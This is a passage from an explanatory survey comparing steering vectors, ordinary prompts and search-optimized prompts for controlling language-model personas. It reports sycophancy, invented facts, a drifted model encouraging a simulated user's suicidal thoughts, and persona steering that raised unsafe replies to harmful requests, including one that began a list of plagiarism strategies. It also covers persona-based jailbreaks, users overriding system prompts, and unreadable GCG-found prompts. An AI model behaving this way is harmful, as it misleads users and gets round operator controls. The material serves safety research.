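If w = (1, 0) and b = −2, a token with the activation (5, 1) gets a strength of 3, and one with (1, 4) gets 0, so steering doesn't change it. Training adjusts w, b and z to make the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. For the persona tests, training uses only replies that a judge rated as coherent and showing the trait, so the PSR model learns only from cases where the prompt worked.

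They tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each steering method until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. They then compared how strongly the steered and prompted replies showed each trait, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
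| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering with PSR in all layers beat the prompt on all three models, though only by about a point on the two Llama models. Varying the strength by token clearly helped with single-layer steering. Across all layers, constant vectors with the same training did about as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from imitating the prompt and spreading the edit over the whole model. This fits Shih and colleagues' finding that a good prompt works through small changes in many layers.

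On AxBench, PSR applied in all layers scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for the prompt. However, its answers on the 2B model were noticeably less relevant to the request. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested format instructions, such as asking for a certain number of sections, and PSR didn't consistently beat prompting on these. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best PSR model 71.9%. A single direction per layer was apparently too simple to capture some of these instructions.

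They also found that, from layer 10 onwards, two differently worded sycophancy instructions put Llama 3.2 3B in states that were further apart than the all-layer PSR model's state was from the state produced by the prompt it imitated. Good sycophancy prompts do not seem to all produce the same state.

### Which behaviours suit a vector

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built difference-of-means vectors from layer 15, and their prompts simply told the model who it was. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, again from 0 to 100:

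| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as sycophancy or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply facts. To sound like Marie Curie, a model needs some knowledge of her life, and naming her in a prompt brings up that knowledge while a vector apparently doesn't. Sycophancy and hallucination, two of the traits used to test optimized prompts, were among the easiest behaviours to strengthen.

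Steering's small leads are weak evidence in its favor, because the paper is inconsistent about which Llama model received the prompts and steering damaged the answers far more than prompting did. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. The steering averages may exaggerate the damage, since they seem to include coefficients too large for practical use. Bas and Novak also found that a bigger separation between the positive and negative examples didn't predict better steering (correlation −0.045). More examples did help, because they allowed larger coefficients before the text degraded.

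How specific the request is matters too. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested targets at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, the model should express autonomy, for instance. At the next, it should do so by describing its decisions as its own, and at the narrowest, it must use the word "self-authored". These are the average scores for personality targets on Gemma-2-9B, on a scale of 0 to 4 that again combines the target, the request and fluency:

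| Level of detail | Difference of means | Trained vector (RePS) | Prompt | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trait | 3.10 | 3.04 | 2.99 | 3.10 |
| Manner of expression | 3.10 | 3.48 | 3.21 | 3.27 |
| Exact wording | 0.05 | 2.12 | 3.17 | 3.47 |

Steering vectors match prompts on general traits but fail badly when the target is exact wording. Xu and colleagues think this helps explain the results on AxBench, whose concepts are often narrow. The pattern also suggests that steering competes best with prompting on persona traits, so an optimized prompt that only matches a vector on those traits may be no better than a plain instruction. However, the pattern varies by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt with three examples beat both vectors even on general personality traits.

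### Control of strength, and using both methods

The obvious advantage of a vector is its dial. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared this dial with prompts on a practical task, summarizing articles and conversations. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B summarized news articles under different prompts and different strengths of a sentiment vector:

| Intervention | Average sentiment |
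|---|---|
| Vector, strength −2 | −0.55 |
| Vector, strength −1 | −0.30 |
| Prompt discouraging positive sentiment | −0.30 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 |
| Prompt encouraging positive sentiment | 0.27 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Vector, strength 2 | 0.79 |

The vector shifted the summaries further in both directions than the prompts, and an operator could also set its strength between the values in the table. On larger models, though, prompting was about as strong as steering and hardly affected the quality of the summaries.

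Steering strength is useful only within a limited range. Beyond a strength of about 2, the summaries got much worse. They first included invented facts that suited the vector, then began repeating words. A model steered towards positive sentiment sometimes made up good news that wasn't in the article. Bas and Novak likewise found that traits became stronger up to a moderate coefficient and then weakened, and that the turning point depended on the behaviour. An operator therefore has to find the useful range for each vector before adjusting the strength is much help.

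A prompt offers only rough equivalents of steering's adjustable strength. Bigelow and colleagues found that adding examples shifts a model's behaviour in a fairly regular way, so changing the number of examples can roughly control the size of the shift. But when Xu and colleagues increased the number from zero to 16, the first few examples often gave most of the improvement, and for exact wording, more examples could make results worse.

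An optimized prompt's strength can be set during the search. Akar's suffixes produced German more often when they were optimized toward a vector of twice the strength, but each new strength requires another search and produces a different text. The frontier from EPO contains prompts with a range of scores, which might allow coarse control of strength. However, those scores measure activations, so equal steps along the frontier needn't produce equal changes in behaviour.

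Someone who controls the running model doesn't have to choose between the two methods. In Braun and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as the vector alone at 1.5. Heyman and Vandeputte saw large gains on format instructions when they combined a prompt with a one-layer PSR model:

| Instructions followed (%) | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
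|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt and PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Combining prompting with steering lowered coherence by two to six points on the three smaller models and by almost nothing on Gemma-2-9B. Braun and colleagues also found that adding a prompt made the damage from strong steering worse, so the combination works best with a vector of moderate strength. They tried switching the vector off at tokens where the activation already showed the trait clearly enough, which protected text quality but weakened the effect.

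An optimized prompt could be combined with an ordinary instruction in the same way. For someone without access to the activations, it may be more useful to know whether adding an optimized prompt improves on a good instruction than to know which of the two works better alone.

### Making steering easier to deploy

Much of the work in steering goes into building and tuning a new vector for every behaviour. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, avoid this with FLAS, a small network that reads a written description of a concept and calculates the edit itself. It moves the activation in several steps, three by default, and recalculates the direction each time:

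h ← h + (T/3) · v(h, t, c)

Here c is the description, t is how far the process has got, and T sets the total strength. If v always gave the same vector, this would be ordinary steering with α = T.

Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on about 16,000 AxBench concepts and tested it on held-out ones, with T fixed at 2. It scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On Gemma-2-9B it scored 1.113 against 1.091, a difference small enough to be chance. Text quality held up well for values of T from 0.5 to 4, so the strength of FLAS is easier to set than that of a plain vector. FLAS depends almost entirely on the written description of the concept, and its score falls to 0.109 without one. In that respect it is closer to a second way of prompting the model than to a fixed vector.

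One of their examples also shows a weakness in AxBench. Both methods had to explain why city lights hide the stars while including "numerical references or identifiers". The prompted model gave a sensible explanation without any numbers and scored 0. FLAS scored 1.2 for an answer that cited 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in environmental damage, figures that appear to be made up. AxBench doesn't score accuracy, so some of FLAS's lead over prompting could come from answers that users would like less.

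Tuning also involves deciding which layers to steer. A fixed choice can backfire. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) found that one standard method made Aya Expanse 8B less likely to show the intended trait in three of six cases. They choose the layers separately for each question. During development, they could try every set of three layers to find the one that most increased the probability of the answer that fitted the trait. That answer isn't known in deployment, so they trained one small model to rank the layers and another to predict whether "Yes" or "No" would fit the trait.

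On questions where steering had room to make a difference, this method kept 93% of the gain from trying every set of layers on Llama 3 8B, and 66% on Aya. But a simpler method, which used one fixed set of layers when the guess was "Yes" and another when it was "No", did as well or better in 19 of 24 comparisons. Guessing the answer therefore provides most of the benefit, which is a problem for open-ended conversation, where there is no yes-or-no answer to guess. Nelwan and Wicaksono measured only the models' answers, and they caution that a matching answer doesn't show that the model's explanation expresses the same trait.

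### What each method costs to run

For every token in its context, including those in the prompt, a model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A prompt's share of this cache equals its share of the tokens. In a conversation of 4,096 tokens, a 400-token instruction takes up about 10% and an eight-token optimized prompt 0.2%. For a vector in a model with 7 billion parameters, *On representation steering* puts the figure at roughly 0.02%. The post gives inconsistent estimates of the extra computation for prompts, but all of them are below 2% even for 400 tokens.

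Operators can further reduce the compute needed for a fixed instruction with prefix caching, which *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) lists among vLLM's current features. The engine processes a shared opening once and reuses the results for later requests. This works for a system prompt but not for a suffix, because the results for a suffix depend on the user's text before it. RESGA's prompts go after the question, so they can't be cached this way, although caching would save little compute on only eight tokens.

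Adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra time. Jin and colleagues found that it raised the time to generate text on Gemma-2-2B from 34.1 to 34.5 milliseconds. More adaptive methods add more time. FLAS slowed generation by 52% on the 2B model and 39% on the 9B model, and HyperSteer more than tripled the time to process the prompt. A method in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) ranks the layers once at the start of each reply. This delays the first word, which matters most for short answers.

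Apart from adding the hooks that the inference engine needs, most of the work in using a plain vector is preparation. This can take little time or memory. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes to work out where and how to steer, with no more graphics memory than the model already uses. Good instructions also take some preparation. Jin and colleagues point out that AxBench's prompting baseline calls GPT-4o-mini to write one for each concept. That is still far less work than RESGA's search, which has to start again for each new trait.

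An optimized prompt adds almost no compute per request once the search is over. One of the AxBench instructions that Jin and colleagues print is about 90 words long, so replacing it with an eight-token optimized prompt would save roughly a hundred tokens per request, but prefix caching removes most of that saving. The saving will therefore rarely justify the search, and an optimized prompt is usually worth finding only if it changes the model's behaviour more reliably than the instruction does.

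## Robustness and side effects in use

Most comparisons so far tested each method on the kind of question it was tuned for, with a single reply and a cooperative user. A deployed chatbot also gets odd questions, long conversations and users whose aims differ from the operator's. Any control method can also change behaviour unintentionally. Nearly all the evidence on these problems comes from steering vectors and hand-written prompts. The experiments on optimized prompts cover little beyond new questions of a familiar kind.

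### Unfamiliar inputs

Saini and colleagues tested their prompts on held-out questions from the same datasets as the training questions. Nobody has shown that a prompt tuned on two-choice political questions stops a model from flattering someone about their business plan. Akar's universal suffixes worked on most new prompts, but a request for German probably works much the same way whatever the topic.

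Hand-written prompts generalize only partly to related behavior. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) gave models principles such as keeping organized and clean, then asked whether they would say other things related to the same trait. The score is the distance the model moves towards one extreme, as a share of the whole range. A model that goes from 80% conscientious answers to 90% scores roughly 0.1, out of a possible 0.2. Many models moved only part of the way, and often more easily in one direction than in the other. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may respond better.

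A steering vector that works on one form of a problem can fail on another. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three small open models. It distinguished between contradicting a text the model has been given and making up facts when there is no text to check. In Llama 3.1 8B, two methods improved accuracy on the test for made-up facts by 50% over the unsteered model. One of them also reduced contradictions of the given text, but the other increased them. In the Gemma and Qwen models, steering hardly affected made-up facts.

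One remedy is conditional steering, which applies the vector only when the model's activations suggest that the input is of the intended kind. When Siu and colleagues steered models to answer harmful requests, this kept the full effect and reduced the side effects. It worked poorly for reducing bias, probably because the questions about bias resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the vector switched on too often. A written instruction can include a condition, such as "when the user asks about medicine", but an eight-token string has little room for one.

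### Long conversations

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from its assigned character during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. A common explanation is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

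Current models still drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student. Language models rated the student's symptoms every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54. The researchers also tried several reminders, each of which the model saw only while writing its next reply:

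| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when the score drifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when the score drifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

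The reminders all slowed the drift but didn't stop it. The last result is probably inflated, because the model writing those instructions saw the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. Some of the decline may also be natural, since the friend's later messages didn't mention the persona again.

The effect of a reminder wore off quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over the four-turn stretches that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 over the others, although the others include the early drop before any reminder. This might favour optimized prompts, since an operator could add eight tokens to every message with almost no extra compute. Nobody has tested whether that would keep a persona stable.

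Repetition seems to help with ordinary instructions. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that models followed the same instructions 26% of the time when they appeared in a tool's description and 65% of the time when they were repeated. What an instruction asked for explained four times as much of the variation as where it appeared. Asking a model whether it remembers an instruction is a poor check of whether it will follow it, because *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes models that can recall a constraint correctly and still break it. Another option is to train the persona into the model. In the simulated public meetings of *Point of Order* (2025), fine-tuned personas changed less over time than prompted ones in 12 of 18 comparisons.

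Drift can also happen without a system prompt. Lu and colleagues measured it along their Assistant Axis, which is the model's mean activation as the default assistant minus its mean activation when playing other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to the default assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

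The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. So the current topic seems to matter a lot, and drift doesn't depend only on the conversation's length. Models further from the assistant end of the axis were also more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

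A steering vector doesn't recede into the past as a system prompt does, because the software adds it again at every token. It also pushes just as hard when the model is already behaving well. Lu and colleagues avoid this with activation capping, which acts only when the activation falls below a threshold τ along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The state (0.5, 3) has drifted too far because its component along v is below τ, so capping moves it to (2, 3). The state (4, 3) is above the threshold, so capping leaves it unchanged.

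Capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the figure may be slightly too high. Their evidence from long conversations consists of case studies. In one, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. However, the coin-toss experiment showed that a vector's effect may not always last.

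### Users who give contrary instructions

Models don't always follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it, even though developers intend the system prompt to take priority. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. When there was a conflict, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%. Without a conflict, the average was 96.6%.

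Models were good at obeying restrictions on topics and opinions (93.8%), which are probably the closest to a persona. They were worst at obeying a ban on all tool use (53.2%).

Telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of conflicts. When the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, compliance was 85.0%, but the model then had to meet two requirements to pass. Each test used a single user message, so a persistent user might override the rule more often.

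Small open models can be much worse at following a system prompt when the user contradicts it. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Each model met at least 94% of the demands when there was no conflict. When the system prompt made one demand and the user made the other, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

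Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score. Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B gave a demand less weight when it was in the system prompt than when both demands were in the user's message. Saini and colleagues used these two models but put their prompts after the user's question, which may be a better position than the system prompt. No one has tested these prompts with a user who says, "Please just agree with me."

A user can't see a steering vector or tell the model to ignore it, although the user's words still affect the activations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that would make it follow the system prompt when instructions conflict. They trained one classifier on each of four conflicts to predict which instruction the model would follow, then averaged the four directions. Steering with the average raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only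 intact replies. The steering worked well in six of eight cases and hardly at all in the other two.

Here too, the direction that best separated the two outcomes steered poorly, raising compliance to only 15.6%. In Qwen 2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b, classifiers trained on one category of conflict performed close to chance on the others, so a vector built from a few conflicts may not work on new ones.

Some of the successes were also poor answers. In one test, the system prompt required the present tense, and the user asked how to save money but wanted the answer in the past tense. The steered model used the future tense and told the user that they wouldn't find any ways to save. The tense checker counted this as following the system prompt because it looked only for past-tense verbs.

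*IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that language-model judges tend to prefer replies that obey the user over replies that obey the system prompt. Most judges did worse than random guessing on a set of examples where the user and the system prompt often conflicted. A test that relies on such a judge could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

### Changes outside the target behaviour

SteeringSafety measures side effects directly. Siu and colleagues steered models to become more harmful, less biased or less prone to hallucination, then tested them on everything else in a collection of 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes:

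entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Changes of +6, −8 and 0 points give √(100/3), or about 5.8. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, so the measure shows how much the model changed but not whether it got worse.

Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2%. It had much larger effects on moral and political judgements and on social behaviours such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation. Sycophancy consistently increased when a model was steered to answer harmful requests. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

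Siu and colleagues normally discard vectors that change the model's answers to ordinary requests too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering usually helped, but when the researchers used it to stop Llama from contradicting the text it was given, the model became partly jailbroken and much more biased. These tests compare steering methods with one another and with the unsteered model, so they can't show whether a prompt would have had fewer side effects.

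Saini and colleagues evaluated optimized prompts by counting active SAE features and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text. Neither measure would reveal a change in the model's refusals or political views.

### How a personality affects safety

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of prompts and vectors on safety. It uses 25 personas based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Some vary one trait, others combine several, and one is a neutral baseline.

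They gave each persona to a model through a system prompt of about 50 words, either alone or with five harmless example exchanges. They also steered the model towards each persona except the neutral one, using a difference-of-means vector for each trait. They then sent the models about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medicine, cybersecurity and violence, and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

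This gave 5,568 judged conditions across four models. A condition is one persona, given by one method and tested in one area and one run, with up to 50 requests. These are the average rates of unsafe replies, with the neutral prompt for comparison:

| Unsafe replies (%) | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
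| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

Steering was by far the most dangerous method on Llama, while persona prompts were the most dangerous on the other three models. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a persona with only one method can miss a model's main weakness.

The researchers also suggest that Gemma and the larger Qwen model resist steering, but the vectors may have been too weak. Gemma's average rate under steering is almost the same as with the neutral prompt, and all 24 steered personas fall between 9.5% and 11.7%. They scaled every trait vector to a length of 1 and used α = 1 on all four models. If Gemma's activations are much longer than Llama's, a vector of the same length would have much less effect. They checked the strength of the persona only on Llama, so the Gemma figures don't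 show that steering a model to the same degree is safer than prompting it.

### The safe persona that became unsafe

On Llama, the personas that were dangerous when prompted often differed from those that were dangerous when steered. The Dark Triad persona below combines manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

| Persona on Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe when prompted (%) | Unsafe when steered (%) |
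|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7 | 81.8 |
| Conscientious | 5.4 | 77.2 |
| Agreeable | 2.7 | 72.3 |
| Open to experience | 10.5 | 81.0 |
| Disagreeable | 11.3 | 45.3 |
| Careless | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| Neurotic | 31.3 | 8.7 |
| Dark Triad | 31.3 | 66.2 |

The conscientious and agreeable persona was the most dangerous when steered, although it was among the safest when prompted. The prompted model refused to explain how to plagiarize without getting caught, while the steered model called plagiarism a vital part of academic work and began a numbered list of strategies. The steered model's unsafe replies were generally coherent, so broken text alone doesn't explain the judge's ratings.

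Steering may have imposed a stronger personality than the prompt did. Li and colleagues first tested this by varying the steering strength α from 0.25 to 2 for five personas. At 0.25, steering produced fewer unsafe replies than prompting on average, but the ranking of the personas was still nearly reversed, with a correlation of −0.90. At every strength, the conscientious and agreeable persona was at least as dangerous as the careless one. But five personas are very few, and across all 24 the rank correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance.

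A language model also rated how strongly each persona came through in answers to 50 harmless questions. Of the strengths tested, α = 1 gave the closest overall match to the prompts, and at that strength the conscientious and agreeable persona was unsafe 81.8% of the time. For this persona alone, 0.75 was a slightly better match. A third control used the example exchanges without any personality, and 2.8% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 3.3% for the neutral prompt. The examples by themselves seem to make the model a little safer, which may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

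I would expect a vector for two traits to be more powerful than a vector for one.

Li and colleagues add the two trait vectors, and the sum is about 1.7 times as long as either one. But the conscientiousness vector alone made 77.2% of replies unsafe, so the extra length can't explain much of the effect.

The paper's explanation for the change in refusals is geometric. Earlier research found a direction in the residual stream that is linked to refusing requests. In Llama, the conscientiousness vector points slightly away from this direction, with an average cosine of −0.16, while the neuroticism vector points slightly towards it, at +0.08. Steering towards conscientiousness would therefore weaken refusals as a side effect, and steering towards neuroticism would strengthen them.

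This explanation fits the extremes of the table better than the rest. Openness has a cosine of only −0.09 but was more dangerous than conscientiousness. The careless persona reverses the conscientiousness vector, which should strengthen refusals, yet it was unsafe 29.5% of the time, about nine times the neutral rate. The disagreeable persona also departs from the explanation's prediction in this way. Steering seems to weaken Llama's refusals in most directions, and the geometry seems to affect how much. Li and colleagues call the explanation partial and specific to Llama.

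The reversal also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons before it answers. At α = 1, the conscientious and agreeable persona was unsafe 51.2% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the careless one. The reversal did not clearly appear in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model.

These results leave the safety of optimized prompts uncertain. In Llama, the two kinds of persona prompt produced similar activations, with average cosines of 0.83 to 0.92, while the cosine between prompted and steered activations fell below 0.2 in some later layers. An optimized prompt is text, but the search selects it for moving activations along a vector's direction, so it could have the side effects of either prompting or steering. Adding RESGA's sycophancy prompt to the same 380 harmful requests and counting the refusals would be a fairly easy test.

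## Whether people can read and audit a machine-found prompt

An operator can read a prompt before deploying it, but can't read a steering vector. How much this helps depends on the prompt. Anyone can search a prompt for unwanted words or compare it with an earlier version, but to understand it, a reader must work out its instructions to the model. Even a clear sentence can affect the model for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and then a reader who understands it will predict the wrong behaviour.

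### RESGA's prompts and their seeds

For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, a RESGA search from random tokens produced "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". The phrase is grammatical English but has nothing to do with flattery or disagreement. There is no evidence that it works because newspaper editors have firm opinions, though a reader might guess so. The corresponding prompt for Qwen mixes pieces of English with Chinese and Korean.

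Inspection can be useful even when a prompt makes no sense. RESGA's prompt against hallucination in Llama was "Ikea Good Donation show indicators -> namely suicides". An operator might reject this on sight to avoid adding the word "suicides" to every conversation.

When Saini and colleagues started the search from an English seed, the prompts stayed closer to English:

| Seed | Error (%) | Optimized prompt | Error (%) |
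|---|---|---|---|
| Let's think critically and disagree if necessary. | 69.2 | think twice and ask if necessary. Yet | 56.3 |
| I will provide an objective and unbiased evaluation. | 72.3 | 000 I will provide an accurate and detailed | 54.2 |
| It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully. | 71.2 | question. It is essential to correct misconceptions | 51.7 |
| Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence. | 72.1 | Let's examine the process step by step. | 59.4 |

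The paper doesn't name the model or task for these four prompts, but the seeds' scores are close to Llama's unprompted sycophancy rate of 72.5%. If the prompts were tested on Llama's sycophancy, the seeds hardly worked, although one of them includes an explicit instruction to disagree. The search replaced "disagree" with "ask", and the error rate fell by 13 points.

The third pair is even more puzzling because both versions ask the model to correct misconceptions, yet their error rates differ by 19 points. Dropping "respectfully" might have made the model more willing to contradict people. The extra word "question" or the different ending might also have mattered. A reader can understand the optimized prompt and still not know which of these changes made it work.

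### Evil twins

The problem is older than the work on personas. In *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023), the researchers looked for unreadable prompts that had the same effect as ordinary ones. They sampled 100 replies to an ordinary prompt and used GCG to find another prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. To compare the two prompts, they estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replies they produce:

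divergence = average of [ln p(reply given the original) − ln p(reply given the twin)]

A divergence of zero means that the two prompts produce the same distribution of replies. For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found a garbled string ending in "of stars efect". Its divergence was 4.4, which means a typical reply was about 80 times less probable with this string than with the original prompt. Given the same 100 replies, GPT-4 reconstructed the prompt as "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Its divergence was 16.3, which makes a typical reply about 12 million times less probable than with the original.

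These factors are so large partly because small differences at each token multiply over a long reply. Most people would consider GPT-4's question a good paraphrase, but the garbled string was the better match by this measure. Across 100 prompts for the open model Vicuna 7B, a search that started from GPT-4's guess improved on it 92% of the time.

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways to make the twins more readable. A fluency penalty removed some of the strange tokens but worsened the match on 70% of prompts. Banning the roughly 15,000 tokens that didn't appear in a collection of English text didn't significantly affect the match, but the strings were still hard to understand.

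### Taking the strings apart

Even the odd tokens in the twins seemed to matter. Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a token that stands for an unknown word, and this usually changed the replies more for the twins than for ordinary prompts. If the twins were a few meaningful words surrounded by junk, replacing the junk should not have changed the replies.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) reached a less pessimistic conclusion. The researchers used GCG to find ten-token prompts that made a model produce a particular short continuation, and kept the 208 that reproduced it exactly in Pythia-6.9B. They then removed tokens from each prompt for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Punctuation, digits, code and similar fragments made up 47% of the removed tokens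 but 24% of those that remained.

The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace, and it often led naturally into the continuation. One string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues." The string's effect is easy to explain afterwards, even though it isn't a sentence.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common alternatives. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some of these tokens were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Others worked like keywords, with only a few substitutes of similar meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Some replacements changed the output in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada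 instead of the largest city in Arizona.

The two papers seem to disagree about how much each token matters, but they measured different things. Melamed and colleagues used a measure that picks up any change in the probability of the replies. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only the model's most likely continuation, which can stay the same while the probabilities shift. Replacing a token with a single unknown-word token may also be unusually disruptive.

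Tests of word order also gave mixed results. In the Pythia models, Melamed and colleagues found that shuffling affected the ordinary prompt more than its optimized twin in essentially every pair. In Mistral 7B, this was true of only 25% of pairs. Rakotonirina and colleagues scored the overlap with the original continuation from 0 to 1. Shuffling every token reduced the score to 0.03, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06, so the strings aren't just collections of keywords.

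Ordinary prompts have some of the same properties. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove an average of 61% of the tokens from natural text without changing the continuation, often leaving text much like a telegram. Readable text can therefore contain many words that don't affect the model's most likely output.

People can partly identify the important tokens. The four researchers labelled tokens by hand, and the tokens they considered important had a median of two working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. But they could see the continuation while labelling, whereas an auditor has to judge a prompt before knowing everything it will do. A persona prompt is also harder to explain this way, because it has to work across many questions instead of producing one known sentence.

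### Why a search returns gibberish

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gibberish to the way researchers set up the search. Given an answer a, the usual method looks for the question q that maximises p(a given q). This problem is ill-posed, meaning it has no single well-defined solution. Many strings can make an answer likely, and most strings aren't sentences.

Bayes' rule adds the missing factor, which is how probable the question was in the first place:

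p(q given a) ∝ p(a given q) × p(q)

Suppose a sensible question gives the answer a probability of 0.6 and has a probability of 10⁻¹² as text. For a meaningless string, these probabilities are 0.9 and 10⁻⁴⁰. The usual search compares only the first probability, so it selects the string. If the two probabilities are multiplied, the sensible question scores more than 10²⁷ times higher.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues sample questions from this distribution. To get a readable starting point, they train a small Llama model to write a question backwards from its answer. The algorithm then proposes small random changes, such as replacing, inserting or deleting a token. It tends to accept changes that increase the product above, but sometimes accepts one that lowers it, so it can move away from a poor solution.

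BayesPrompt was tested on 371 factual questions. Its prompts were more fluent than those from GCG and two other searches, and they made the right answer only slightly less probable than the real questions did. A language-model judge chose the BayesPrompt question as the most plausible in 329 cases, but the judge's comparison was unfair because BayesPrompt started from a readable question and the other searches started from random tokens.

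Leaving p(q) out of the objective doesn't fully explain the gibberish. One comparison method was GCG with p(q) added, a term similar to RESGA's fluency penalty. From a random start, it still returned strings such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for the tennis player Roger Federer. When it started from the backward model's question, it came close to BayesPrompt on both measures. The starting point therefore matters a lot, which fits the results with seeds and with Akar's halfway rewrites.

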